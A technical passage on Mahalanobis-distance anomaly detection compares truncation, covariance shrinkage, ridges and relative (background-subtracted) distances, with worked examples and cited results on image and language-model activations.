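Truncation reduces the random variation in the scores of normal inputs, but the detector can no longer detect deviations in the discarded directions. In Rippel and colleagues' experiments, keeping only the high-variance components lowered the false-alarm rate but also worsened detection.

A short calculation shows when dropping a direction pays. Suppose the score uses m directions and an anomaly adds δ to it in total. For Gaussian activations the standard deviation of normal scores is √(2m), so the shift is δ/√(2m) standard deviations. Dropping a direction that contributes t of that total changes the shift to

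(δ − t)/√(2(m − 1)).

This is larger than before if t is less than about δ/(2m), which is half the average contribution. So a direction is worth keeping if the anomaly's excess along it is more than about half the average.

The normal data determine m and the standard deviation, but they contain no information about t. In the earlier example, an anomaly displaced only within the top 100 of 768 directions stood out much better when the distance used those directions alone, but an anomaly displaced only within the other 668 would then be undetectable. The normal data are the same in both cases, so no rule based on them alone can choose the better cut-off for each.

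The share of variance explained doesn't settle which side to keep either. *SubspaceAD* (2026), a detector for industrial inspection that needs only a few normal images, also finds the top directions that hold a chosen share of the variance. But it then scores the part of the activation outside them:

‖(z − μ) − CCᵀ(z − μ)‖²,

where the columns of C are the top directions. It thus discards what Bolluyt and Comaniciu keep, on the basis of the same kind of threshold. It also leaves the remaining directions unwhitened, which cost the autoencoder of Di Salvo and colleagues about 4.5 points of AUROC on average.

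An engineer who has examples of anomalies can do better than either rule, at least on those examples. In *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection*, Gula and Bertoldo (2023) picked directions one at a time from the activations of a smaller EfficientNet, each time adding the one that most improved the AUROC on MVTec AD. Fewer than ten directions gave nearly perfect detection for seven of the 15 kinds of product and material. Keeping the highest-variance or the lowest-variance directions was generally much worse, even at the best cut-off. Gula and Bertoldo suspect that selecting by variance brings in irrelevant directions from either end.

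However, they chose and tested the directions on the same images, as they acknowledge. With an average of 115 test images for each kind and up to a thousand directions to choose from, some combinations will look excellent by chance. The 79.72% that Ren and colleagues got from the top 76 directions has a milder form of the same weakness, because they found that cut-off by searching on the test anomalies. When Gula and Bertoldo chose directions using one type of defect and tested them on the others, the method did not generalise well. Even real anomalies are a reliable guide to the cut-off only if later ones deviate in the same directions.

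## How does shrinkage change the score, and how much is right?

Shrinkage keeps every direction but lowers the weight of the narrowest ones, whereas truncation drops some directions and keeps the rest at full weight. Shrinkage clearly helps when the number of examples is below or only slightly above the number of dimensions, because the smallest fitted variances are then mostly error. With plenty of data, it helps only if anomalies deviate mainly along the wider directions, and hurts if they deviate along the narrow ones.

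### What happens to the eigenvalues

Let S be the fitted covariance and λ̄ = tr S/d its average eigenvalue. With the scaled identity as the target, the shrunk covariance is

Σ_α = (1 − α)S + αλ̄I.

Shrinking the covariance matrix towards a multiple of the identity doesn't change its eigenvectors. It moves each eigenvalue λᵢ towards the average eigenvalue λ̄, giving (1 − α)λᵢ + αλ̄.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 10, 1 and 0.01, so their mean λ̄ is 3.67. Shrinkage with α = 0.1 changes them to 9.37, 1.27 and 0.38. The weight of the widest direction hardly changes, but the weight of the narrowest falls from 100 to 2.7. An input three standard deviations (0.3 units) from the mean along the narrowest direction therefore adds 0.24 to the score instead of 9.

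The changeover comes at an eigenvalue of αλ̄/(1 − α), or 0.41 in this example. Directions with eigenvalues well above this keep nearly their full Mahalanobis weight. Those well below it all get weights near 1/(αλ̄), so they count much as they would in a Euclidean distance. In the spectrum used earlier, where each of 768 eigenvalues is 1% smaller than the one before, α = 0.1 puts the changeover at about the 422nd direction. The average normal score drops from 768 to about 467, and the narrower half of the directions contributes 21% of it instead of half. Changing α therefore requires resetting the threshold.

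### Ridges and pseudo-inverses

A ridge is a small constant ε that engineers add to the diagonal of S to make it invertible. With a tied covariance, a ridge of ε = αλ̄/(1 − α) gives the same ranking of inputs as shrinkage, because S + εI is then a constant multiple of Σ_α. The table compares the weights in the three-eigenvalue example, with the earlier ridge of 0.00001.

| Method | Weight at λ = 10 | Weight at λ = 1 | Weight at λ = 0.01 |
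|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Mahalanobis | 0.10 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Ridge, ε = 0.00001 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 99.9 |
| Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 2.7 |
| Shrinkage, α = 1 (Euclidean) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Last direction dropped | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 |

Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, object to a method similar to the ridge that adds a small diagonal matrix to S to represent measurement error. The resulting matrix is invertible, but it is so close to S that inverting it still amplifies estimation error.

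A tiny ridge gives enormous weight to directions whose fitted variance is exactly zero, whereas a pseudo-inverse gives them none. *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks using Distance to Modelled Embedding* (2021) describes computing the Mahalanobis distance only within a k-dimensional subspace fitted to the training activations, a more deliberate alternative to the pseudo-inverse. The covariance within that subspace always has an inverse, and the choice of k controls how much noise enters it.

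### Estimating α from normal data

Ledoit and Wolf choose α to minimise the expected squared error of the covariance matrix, summed over all its entries. They divide the sum by d, which doesn't affect the choice. Let a² be the squared difference between the true covariance Σ and its own average-variance target, and b² the expected squared error of S, both measured this way. The best α is

α = b²/(a² + b²).

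If S is accurate, b² is small and there is little reason to shrink. If all the true variances are equal and the coordinates are uncorrelated, the target is exactly right, so a² is zero and α should be 1. Shrinkage reduces the expected squared error by the fraction α, so it helps little when α is small.

Both a² and b² depend on the unknown Σ, but we can estimate them from the same activations:

1. Subtract the mean (for a tied covariance, each class's own mean) to get deviations x₁, …, xₙ, and compute S.
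2. Compute the squared difference between S and λ̄I. This estimates a² + b².
3. Estimate b² by measuring how far each single-example matrix xᵢxᵢᵀ lies from S. Add up the squared differences and divide by n².
4. Divide the second estimate by the first, and cap the result at 1.

For Gaussian data with the sloping spectrum above, the best α is about 0.15 with 1,536 examples, 0.034 with 7,680 and 0.0035 with 76,800. The method does not require Gaussian data. This matters for activations because large variation in their lengths increases the error in S, and step 3 captures this increase.

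Chen, Wiesel and colleagues (2009), in *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation*, improve on this for data that really are Gaussian. They start from the formula for the ideal α, insert a first guess at Σ, use the resulting α to get a better guess, and repeat. The iterations converge to a closed formula, oracle-approximating shrinkage:

α = [(1 − 2/d) tr(S²) + (tr S)²] / [(n + 1 − 2/d)(tr(S²) − (tr S)²/d)],

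again capped at 1.

The difference is largest for very small samples. With a single example and a known mean, S equals x₁x₁ᵀ, so the error estimated in step 3 above is zero and α is 0. Chen and colleagues' formula gives 1, which is far more sensible. In their simulations it was more accurate than the Ledoit–Wolf estimate, especially when n was much smaller than d. But it uses only S and the sample size, so it doesn't account for the extra error from varying lengths and would tend to shrink too little when activations are heavy-tailed.

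### Diagonal targets and nonlinear shrinkage

The identity target assumes that all coordinates have similar variances. If two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 0.01, the identity target with α = 0.1 raises the smaller variance to about 5, even though there is no correlation to correct. A diagonal target, which keeps each coordinate's own variance, leaves both unchanged. The formula becomes (1 − α)S + α diag(S), which multiplies every covariance between different coordinates by 1 − α. This usually changes the eigendirections, and the result depends on the choice of coordinates. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation and then shrinking towards the identity gives the same distance.

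At α = 1, only the variances remain. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) call this the Van Ness estimator, after a 1980 paper.

Another weakness of linear shrinkage is that it adds the same αλ̄ to every eigenvalue, including those already estimated well. Suppose half the true variances are 1 and half are 0.001, and there are ten examples per dimension. Most of the fitted eigenvalues in the low-variance half will be within a factor of two of the truth, but the best linear α, about 0.09, raises them from about 0.001 to 0.047.

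Nonlinear shrinkage keeps the fitted eigendirections but corrects each eigenvalue separately, aiming for the true variance along that fitted direction. Ledoit and Wolf (2015) first estimate the true eigenvalues, then use those estimates to derive the correction, which gives the best estimator that keeps the fitted eigendirections. In the example, nonlinear shrinkage could leave the narrow half narrow.

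### Why the best covariance estimate need not give the best detector

Ledoit and Wolf minimise squared error, so an error of 0.1 counts the same in a variance of 10 as in a variance of 0.01. A detector divides by these variances, so the second error affects its score far more. If the fitted eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0.01 were exactly right, shrinking them with α = 0.1 would add 0.40 to the squared error through the largest and 0.13 through the smallest. But it would raise the largest one's weight in the score by just 7%, while reducing the smallest one's by a factor of 38.

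Even a perfect covariance can be the wrong one to use. Suppose we know the true variances, and an anomaly raises the average squared deviation along direction i by cᵢ. If direction i has weight wᵢ, the anomaly raises the score by ∑wᵢcᵢ, while the scores of Gaussian normal inputs have a standard deviation of √(2∑wᵢ²λᵢ²). The ratio of the two is largest when

wᵢ is proportional to cᵢ/λᵢ².

The Mahalanobis weights 1/λᵢ are therefore ideal if the anomaly's excess is proportional to the variance. If the excess is proportional to the square of the variance, Euclidean distance is ideal and α should be 1. If the excess is equal in every direction, the ideal weights are 1/λᵢ², which emphasise low-variance directions even more than the Mahalanobis distance does, so any shrinkage makes detection worse.

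Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, computed principal components from ImageNet activations and anomalous ones together, then kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 components that gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average across four classifiers. ImageNet has over a million training images, so estimation error is unlikely to explain the gain. The best choice of components depended on the anomalies, though. For one vision transformer, the 32 components that helped most with one set of anomalies made two other sets harder to detect.

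Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, tested the full range of α. The detector's inputs are 77 numbers that describe how switching off various attention heads (components of a transformer) or adding noise shifts a network's activation, not the raw activations themselves. Balachandran standardised these numbers first, so α = 1 amounts to a diagonal covariance in the original units. The AUROCs below are averages over five runs.

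| Normal data → anomalies | α = 0 (%) | Ledoit–Wolf α (%) | α = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews → newsgroup posts | 86.8 | 86.8 | 90.8 |
| The same, with noise instead of switched-off heads | 83.0 | 83.8 | 90.7 |
| Film reviews → sentences from an inference test | 83.8 | 83.7 | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| Scanned documents → advertisements | 93.4 | 93.6 | 95.3 |
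| Scanned documents → forms | 89.1 | 89.1 | 88.1 |

The automatic α gave nearly the same result as no shrinkage, so estimation error seems to have been small. But the best α in the sweep was always at one end of the range, 1 in four cases and 0 in two. It was at opposite ends for the two film-review rows without added noise, even though they have the same normal data and the same network.

Balachandran attributes the gains to the directions in which the anomalies deviated. In four settings, 86–94% of the squared shift between the normal and anomalous means lay in the tenth of directions with the highest variance. The tenth with the lowest variance contained at most 0.5% of the squared shift but accounted for 9–27% of the Mahalanobis separation. This fits the calculation above, but the evidence comes from one researcher's preprint and an unusual set of features. Balachandran also reports that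 Li and colleagues improved detection by moving the covariance of ImageNet activations towards the identity matrix.

### What shrinkage does with a handful of examples

Estimation error matters most when each class has only a few examples. Talur and colleagues studied classifiers that sort requests to a chatbot by what the user wants. The anomalies were requests of a kind the classifier had never seen. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 768-dimensional activations, on 5 or 10 examples per class, and repeated each experiment 20 times with new examples. The table lists the average AUROC in order of the total number of examples. Coarse ROSTD is the ROSTD dataset with its classes merged into three.

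| Dataset, examples per class | Total examples | Pseudo-inverse (%) | Diagonal (%) | α = 0.1 (%) | Ledoit–Wolf α (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse ROSTD, 5 | 15 | 71.39 | 94.79 | 94.94 | 94.93 |
| SNIPS, 5 | 25 | 76.63 | 90.46 | 90.23 | 90.23 |
| Coarse ROSTD, 10 | 30 | 87.23 | 95.99 | 96.48 | 96.45 |
| SNIPS, 10 | 50 | 85.27 | 90.57 | 90.68 | 90.67 |
| ROSTD, 5 | 60 | 85.13 | 93.87 | 94.39 | 94.33 |
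| ROSTD, 10 | 120 | 94.44 | 96.79 | 97.37 | 97.27 |
| CLINC150, 5 | 750 | 94.34 | 94.42 | 94.84 | 94.76 |
| CLINC150, 10 | 1,500 | 96.07 | 95.73 | 96.05 | 96.00 |

On coarse ROSTD with five examples per class, shrinkage raised the AUROC by more than 23 points. On CLINC150, which has 150 classes, the gain was half a point with five examples per class and disappeared with ten.

The large gains come from directions that the pseudo-inverse ignores and shrinkage weights heavily. Fifteen activations span at most 14 directions, so the pseudo-inverse ignores at least 754 of the 768. The fitted eigenvalues average about 55λ̄ in those 14 directions, while shrinkage with α = 0.1 assigns 0.1λ̄ to the others. Each unobserved direction therefore gets about 500 times the weight of a typical observed one, and the score mostly measures how far an input lies outside the span of the 15 examples. Changing α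 mainly rescales this part of the score, which would explain why a fixed α of 0.1 did as well as the Ledoit–Wolf value.

The diagonal matrix came within 0.6 points of the best shrunk one in every case, and was slightly better on SNIPS with five examples. The diagonal matrix ignores correlations, but so few examples may contain little usable information about them. This doesn't make the diagonal matrix a good default for larger samples. In Rippel and colleagues' industrial-inspection experiments, nearly all of the gain over Euclidean distance came from the correlations.

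The results for CLINC150 are more surprising, because with 750 examples in 768 dimensions, the smallest nonzero eigenvalues should be far too low and the pseudo-inverse should do badly. The pseudo-inverse may have discarded the worst of these eigenvalues as rounding error.

Talur and colleagues also tested whether the covariance estimate was limiting detection. They kept the RoBERTa model trained on five examples per class of ROSTD, but computed its covariance from about 30,000 training activations instead of 60. The AUROC rose from 84.98% to 98.92%, and the FPR95 fell from 75.4% to 4.9%. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 activations. So the model had learned useful activations from very few examples, but 60 activations were too few to estimate the covariance well. Shrinkage with 60 examples recovered about two-thirds of the improvement in AUROC.

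Shrinkage does not always help this much when samples are small. *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that shrinkage with an automatically chosen α had "limited impact" on the performance of the detector of Rippel and colleagues.

### Adjusting the covariance for each input

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, worry about fitted variances that are too high. A few odd training inputs can inflate the variance along some direction, and an anomaly that deviates the same way will then look ordinary. Their method changes the covariance for every new input:

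1. Divide all activations by their length and fit the tied covariance Σ.
2. For a new activation, take its component r in the low-variance directions.
3. Replace Σ by Σ − rrᵀ.
4. Compute the smallest distance to a class mean with the new matrix.

Guo and colleagues report that rᵀΣ⁻¹r is far above 1 in practice, so the matrix left after the subtraction has a negative variance in some direction. Suppose the variances are 1 and 0.01, the class mean is at the origin, and an activation lies 3 units out along the wide direction and 1 unit out along the narrow one. The plain squared distance is 9 + 100 = 109. Subtracting 1² from the narrow variance leaves −0.99, so the narrow direction contributes −1.01 instead of 100, and the score falls to about 8. At least when the class means are close to zero along the low-variance directions, the method therefore acts more like truncation than like the increase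 in sensitivity along r that Guo and colleagues describe.

The table gives their average FPR95 over six sets of anomalies.

| Classifier and normal data | Plain Mahalanobis (%) | Normalised baseline (%) | Full method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 47.64 | 18.86 | 14.63 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 58.08 | 35.84 | 29.98 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80.63 | 60.43 | 51.77 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 27.11 | 33.16 | 26.94 |

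For the first three classifiers, the normalised baseline already achieved most of the gain over the plain distance. For the ViT, the full method was not meaningfully better than the plain distance, and for DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, it lowered the FPR95 only from 39.3% to 38.2%. The full method also computes its covariance around the class means, which the baseline apparently does not. Guo and colleagues do not report results for Mahalanobis++, which combines normalised activations with a tied covariance but omits the adjustment, so we can't tell how much the adjustment itself contributes. The best evidence that it helps comes from the ResNet-50, where restricting the adjustment to the low-variance directions lowered the FPR95 from 60.5% to 51.8%.

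### Telling estimation error from signal

To check whether a narrow direction is really narrow, an engineer can fit the eigendirections to four-fifths of the normal data and measure the variance of the remaining fifth along each one, averaging over neighbouring directions to reduce noise. If the fitted variance is 0.01 and the held-out variance is 0.3, the low value was an artefact, and raising it to 0.38 is roughly the right correction. If the held-out variance is 0.012, the direction is truly narrow, and raising its variance to 0.38 removes about 97% of its proper weight. Replacing the fitted eigenvalues with the held-out variances is itself a simple form of nonlinear shrinkage.

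With fewer examples than dimensions, some shrinkage is necessary, and α = 0.1 or the Ledoit–Wolf value is a reasonable choice. With ten or more examples per dimension, the Ledoit–Wolf value is a sensible starting point, but the held-out check may show that even this is too much for the narrowest directions. Shrinking well beyond the Ledoit–Wolf value assumes that anomalies will deviate along the wide directions. It would have helped with Balachandran's newsgroup posts, but it would probably have hurt detection of the scratched bottles in industrial inspection, where the low-variance directions carried most of the signal.

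## What does subtracting a background distance do?

Shrinkage changes the weight of a direction according to how much normal data vary along it. The relative distance, which subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian, instead removes the directions along which all the class means coincide and keeps those that separate the classes. This helps if the anomaly is an unseen class of the same general kind as the known ones. But the relative distance doesn't change if the anomaly deviates only along the removed directions.

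### Definition and algorithm

Ren and colleagues compute everything from the activations that the tied distance already uses.

1. Compute the class means μₖ and the tied covariance Σ.
2. Ignore the labels and compute the mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀ of all the activations.
3. For a new activation, compute the squared distance to each class with Σ and the squared distance to the background with Σ₀.
4. Subtract the background distance from the smallest class distance.

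In symbols,

R(z) = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ) − (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀).

There is nothing to tune. The background distance is the same for every class, so subtracting it does not change which class is nearest.

The idea came from work on generative models, where an input's density can be a poor guide to whether it is an anomaly. Some of the same researchers had found that dividing this density by the density under a background model worked better. Speaker recognition used such ratios much earlier. *Remarks on Optimal Scores for Speaker Recognition* (Wang, 2020) traces them to systems that divided a recording's likelihood under one speaker's model by its likelihood under a "universal background model" of speech in general.

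For Gaussians, subtracting distances amounts to dividing densities. Let Rₖ(z) be the squared distance to class k minus the background distance. With the sign adjusted, the formula that Linderman and colleagues give is

Rₖ(z) = −2 log [p(z | k) / p₀(z)] + log det Σ₀ − log det Σ.

The two log-determinants are the same for every input and every class, so they do not affect the ranking. Ren and colleagues also tried replacing the Gaussians with normalising flows, which are neural networks that learn a density. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, dividing by the background density raised the AUROC from 76.10% to 78.34%, a smaller gain than with Gaussians.

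### Which directions cancel?

Ren and colleagues say that where the classes share features, the class Gaussians and the background Gaussian are nearly equal, so their distances nearly cancel. The definitions imply a stronger result, which Ren and colleagues do not state.

Let B be the covariance of the class means around μ₀, weighted by class size. The marginal covariance is then exactly Σ₀ = Σ + B, and

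Σ⁻¹ − Σ₀⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹BΣ₀⁻¹.

The matrix on the left defines the quadratic part of the relative distance. The deviations of K class means from the overall mean span at most K − 1 dimensions, so B and the product on the right have rank at most K − 1. The rest of the relative distance depends on z only through the products (μₖ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ₀), which involve the same directions. The relative distance therefore depends on at most K − 1 numbers computed from the activation, however many dimensions the activation has. These numbers are the coordinates that Fisher's discriminant analysis uses to tell the classes apart.

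To see what weight each of these directions gets, whiten the activations with Σ and rotate them so that B becomes diagonal. Let w be the position of an activation along one axis, mₖ the mean of class k and b the between-class variance, all measured from the overall mean. The axis contributes

(w − mₖ)² − w²/(1 + b) = [b/(1 + b)] w² − 2mₖw + mₖ².

The contribution vanishes if b is zero, because every mₖ is then zero. When b is large, the quadratic weight is close to 1, as in the plain distance. Wang derives the same weight as ε²/(ε² + σ²), where ε² is the variance between speakers and σ² is the variance within one speaker's recordings.

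How many directions the subtraction discards depends on the number of classes. It discards at least 503 of 512 for a ResNet with 512-dimensional activations trained on CIFAR-10, and at least 541 of 640 in Ren and colleagues' experiment with CIFAR-100. An ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes and 768 dimensions can have a positive b in every direction, in which case the relative distance only reweights the directions. With a single class and its own data as the background, Σ₀ equals Σ and every input scores zero.

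### An example with two classes

In an example with 100 whitened dimensions, two equal-sized classes have means at −3 and +3 on the first axis. The between-class variance is 9 on that axis and zero on the others. A normal input has a plain distance of about 100 ± 14 and a relative distance of about 0 ± 1.4.

An anomaly midway between the classes but typical in the other 99 dimensions has a plain distance of 9 + 99 = 108, well within the normal range. Its relative distance is 9, more than six standard deviations above normal, because the subtraction removes the noise from those 99 dimensions.

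A second anomaly is an ordinary member of one class except for a shift of 10 along the second axis. The shift adds 100 to its plain distance, which is seven standard deviations of that distance. It doesn't change the relative distance, because the anomaly's density falls by the same factor, about 5 × 10²¹, under both its class and the background, so the ratio of the two densities stays the same.

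The relative distance can also be misleading along the directions it keeps. Completing the square in the formula above shows that the most normal position is (1 + 1/b)mₖ, which is further out than the class mean. The table gives the size of this effect for two equally large classes on a single axis.

| Standard deviations between the class means | b | Quadratic weight | Most normal position, in standard deviations beyond the class mean |
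|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 6 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The effect is negligible for well-separated classes. But if the class means are one standard deviation apart, the relative distance gives an input four standard deviations beyond its class mean the same score as one exactly at the mean. The plain distance would score the first input 16 higher. So if classes overlap along some direction, the relative distance can accept an anomaly that exaggerates the difference between them.

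Wang describes the same limit differently. If the variance between classes is small compared with the variance within them, the quadratic term nearly disappears, and the score behaves more like the cosine similarity between the activation and the class mean than like a distance.

### The simulation of Ren and colleagues

Ren and colleagues' simulation is a larger version of this example, with 1,024 dimensions and two classes of 10,000 training points each. The class means are −1 and +1 in the first dimension, the anomalies are centred on −3 and +3, and the standard deviation is 0.25 in every dimension. The plain distance had an AUROC of 83.13%, while the relative distance separated the anomalies perfectly (100%).

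The formulas reproduce both figures. The class means are at ±4 standard deviations and the anomalies at ±12, so an anomaly is 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean. This adds 8² = 64 to the plain distance, which already varies by about 45 between normal points, and implies an AUROC of about 83%. The relative distance is about 0 ± 1.4 for normal points and about 56 for anomalies.

Ren and colleagues explain the result differently, saying that the log-density ratio is above zero for normal points and nearly zero for anomalies because neither Gaussian fits an anomaly. By the formulas, the ratio averages about 1.4 for normal points and −27 for anomalies. The wider background Gaussian fits the anomalies badly, but the class Gaussians fit them far worse. Their own histogram is consistent with this, with relative distances near zero for normal points and positive for anomalies.

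The simulation also places the anomalies on the one axis that separates the classes, which is where the method works best. If they were displaced by the same 8 standard deviations along any other axis, the plain distance would still have an AUROC of about 83%, but the relative distance would do no better than chance.

Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in real activations, using CIFAR-100 as the normal data. Subtracting the background distance reduced the contributions of the low-variance directions to nearly zero, while the highest-variance directions could still separate CIFAR-10 images from the normal data. Their explanation holds only if the class means differ mainly along the high-variance directions, which is plausible for a trained classifier but not guaranteed.

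### What kind of anomaly is the relative distance a test for?

The background Gaussian also describes an input from a new class. Suppose the new class has the same covariance Σ as the others, and its mean is drawn from a Gaussian with centre μ₀ and covariance B, the observed covariance of the known class means. An input from this class then follows a Gaussian with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ + B, which is the background Gaussian. The relative distance therefore compares two explanations of an input, that it belongs to a known class or to a new class from the same population.

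Wang proves that, if the model is right, the density ratio is the best possible score for deciding whether a recording comes from a particular speaker or from someone else. One threshold then works for all speakers.

Linderman and colleagues extend the comparison to many known classes with a Dirichlet process mixture, a model that always reserves some probability for a class it has never seen. For equally large classes of N examples with accurately estimated means, and with the new class's mean distributed as above, the log-odds that an input belongs to a known class are

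log(N/a) + log ∑ₖ exp[½(c − Rₖ(z))],

where c = log det Σ₀ − log det Σ and the parameter a sets how probable a new class was beforehand. Keeping only the largest term of the sum gives ½(c − R(z)), so ranking inputs by relative distance is nearly the same as ranking them by these odds. The approximation is off by at most log K, which is 6.9 for 1,000 classes, and the error is that large only if all the classes fit equally well.

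Their proof also requires the covariance within classes to be small compared with the marginal covariance, because they give the new class's mean the covariance Σ₀ instead of B and so count the variation within classes twice. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they used the covariance of the class means, and the AUROCs of the mixture model and the relative distance differed by at most 0.01 points. On ImageNet they used the covariance of all the data, and the AUROCs differed by up to 0.75 points.

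The model also leads to a correction for classes with few examples, whose means are uncertain. Wang moves each estimated class mean towards the overall mean by multiplying its deviation along each axis by nb/(nb + 1), where n is the number of examples in the class. With five examples, this factor is 0.56 if b is 0.25 and 0.98 if b is 9. The correction therefore mostly affects directions with small b, along which the classes overlap.

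All of this assumes that a new class differs from the known classes only in the ways that the known classes differ from one another. That is reasonable for an unseen bird species if the detector was fitted to a hundred others, but not for a damaged camera lens, an unfamiliar drawing style or a scratch on a bottle, unless the known classes happen to differ in similar ways.

### How much signal does the subtraction discard?

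*WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on this, although it does not test the relative distance. It whitens activations with the within-class covariance and splits them into two parts. The first contains the directions with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance, and the second contains the rest. The detector's score is the distance to the nearest class mean in the first part plus a multiple of the distance to the overall mean in the second.

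For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the first part has 1,000 of the 2,048 dimensions. The 1,000 class means span at most 999 dimensions, so they all coincide in the second part, which the relative distance would discard. The second part alone had an average AUROC of 86.56% over six sets of anomalies, compared with 86.64% for the plain distance on all 2,048 dimensions. A detector can therefore catch these anomalies about as well as the full distance does without using any difference between the class means.

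The two parts detected different anomalies. The first had a lower FPR95 on two collections of scene photographs and one of plants and animals, while the second did better on textures and two sets of more varied images. Using both raised the AUROC to 87.23%. For a vision transformer, the second part alone reached 93.72%, the plain distance 94.27% and the combination 94.44%. In that model, however, the class means can still differ along some directions in the second part.

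These results show that the discarded directions can carry a strong signal, but the relative distance might still have done as well or better overall on the same anomalies, because removing those directions also removes their noise. The combined score keeps both signals, but an engineer has to choose the weight between them. Chen, Lin and colleagues used a weight of 5 for the ResNet and 1 for the transformer, and on the ResNet a wide range of weights beat either part alone.

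### Using the same data as background

Fitting the background to the same activations requires no extra data, but the cancellation is exact only if both covariances use the same divisor. Suppose an engineer has 10 examples in each of 150 classes and divides by n − K = 1,350 for the tied covariance but by n = 1,500 for the marginal one. The tied variances are then 11% too large for exact cancellation. In a direction where the class means coincide, a deviation that adds 100 to the marginal distance adds only 90 to the tied distance. The relative distance falls by 10, so an anomaly scores as more normal the further it deviates in that direction.

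Regularising both matrices with the same ridge leaves their difference equal to B, so the cancellation is still exact. Shrinking each matrix towards its own average variance makes the cancellation inexact, even with the same α, because the average is higher for the marginal covariance. The directions that used to cancel then get a small positive weight. This could help detect anomalies that the exact version would miss, but the weight is a side effect of shrinkage rather than a deliberate choice.

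### Using a broad corpus as background

Text generation often comes without class labels, so the normal data form a single group, and subtracting a background distance fitted to the same data gives zero. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) therefore fitted the background to other text. For a summarisation model, the normal data were 10,000 BBC news articles and the background data were 10,000 pages from C4, a large collection of English web pages. For a translation model, the normal data were 100,000 sentence pairs from its training set and the background data were 100,000 pairs from the web collection ParaCrawl. Each activation was the average of the final encoder layer's vectors over the words or word fragments of the input.

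They also built a detector from the decoder's activations. They fitted the normal Gaussian to activations from human-written summaries or translations, and the background Gaussian to activations from the model's own outputs for web text. Using the model's outputs meant they didn't need human-written summaries of the web pages, and they expected flaws in those outputs to sharpen the contrast.

With a separate background, the covariances no longer differ by B, and the weights depend on how the two datasets vary. If the normal data have variance s² along some direction and the background has variance t², the quadratic weight is

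1/s² − 1/t².

With s² = 1 and t² = 4, the weight is 0.75, so large deviations still look anomalous. With t² = 0.5, the weight is −1, and inputs look more normal the further they deviate. The background data should therefore vary more than the normal data in every direction where anomalies might lie. A varied corpus makes this likely but doesn't guarantee it.

In one translation test, replacing ParaCrawl with individual sentences from C4 as the background data gave very similar results. Both corpora are broad collections of web text, so the test is weak evidence of how a different kind of background would perform.

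Subtracting this background distance can change the meaning of the score. When the anomalies were legal documents, the plain distance on the translation model's encoder activations had an AUROC of 51.1%, and the relative distance had 38.9%. An AUROC below 50% means that the detector tends to rank legal text as more normal than the normal test data. Ren, Luo and colleagues point out that the legal text shares many words with the training data. The model also translated it better than held-out sentences from its own training distribution, with a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) of 53.8 against 41.8. Accepting these documents may be fine for an operator who wants to catch bad translations, but not for one who wants to catch every change of domain.

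With two datasets, an engineer could also train a classifier to tell them apart. If both Gaussians had the same covariance, the quadratic terms would cancel and the relative distance would be a linear function of z, as in logistic regression. A linear score keeps falling as an activation moves away from the background, so an extreme anomaly on the far side of the normal data would get the most normal score. Separate covariances avoid this in directions where the background varies more than the normal data.

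Logistic regression detected news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail better than the relative distance did, with an AUROC of 99.7% against 82.8% on encoder activations. But its scores for other publishers' news overlapped heavily with those for informal stories and dialogue. The relative distance placed other publishers' news between the BBC articles and the informal text, which is more useful if the operator wants to accept inputs that are only slightly unfamiliar.

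### Using a diagonal covariance as background

A third background needs neither labels nor a second dataset. It keeps the mean and variance of each coordinate but sets the covariances between coordinates to zero. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) uses this background in its "Simplified Relative Mahalanobis distance" for language-model activations.

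Some algebra shows what a diagonal background would do. After dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, the score is

(z − μ)ᵀ(C⁻¹ − I)(z − μ),

where C is the correlation matrix. An eigendirection of C with eigenvalue c gets weight 1/c − 1. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix average 1, so unless the coordinates are uncorrelated, some weights are positive and others negative. The score is zero on average for normal inputs. It rises when an input breaks the usual correlations and falls when an input exaggerates them.

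For two coordinates with a correlation of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1 and the weights are −0.47 and 9. An input one standard deviation above the mean in the first coordinate and one below in the second scores 18. An input three standard deviations above the mean in both scores −8.5, so it looks more normal than the average normal input.

This background therefore emphasises nearly the opposite directions from the same-data background with classes, at least if the class means differ mainly along high-variance directions. It gives more weight to combinations of coordinates that hardly vary in normal data, which held most of the information for detecting flaws in Rippel and colleagues' product photographs. But it makes inputs look more normal the further they deviate along the main axes of correlation, so it could miss anomalies like the CIFAR-10 pictures, which Ren and colleagues found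 to differ from CIFAR-100 pictures mainly along high-variance directions.

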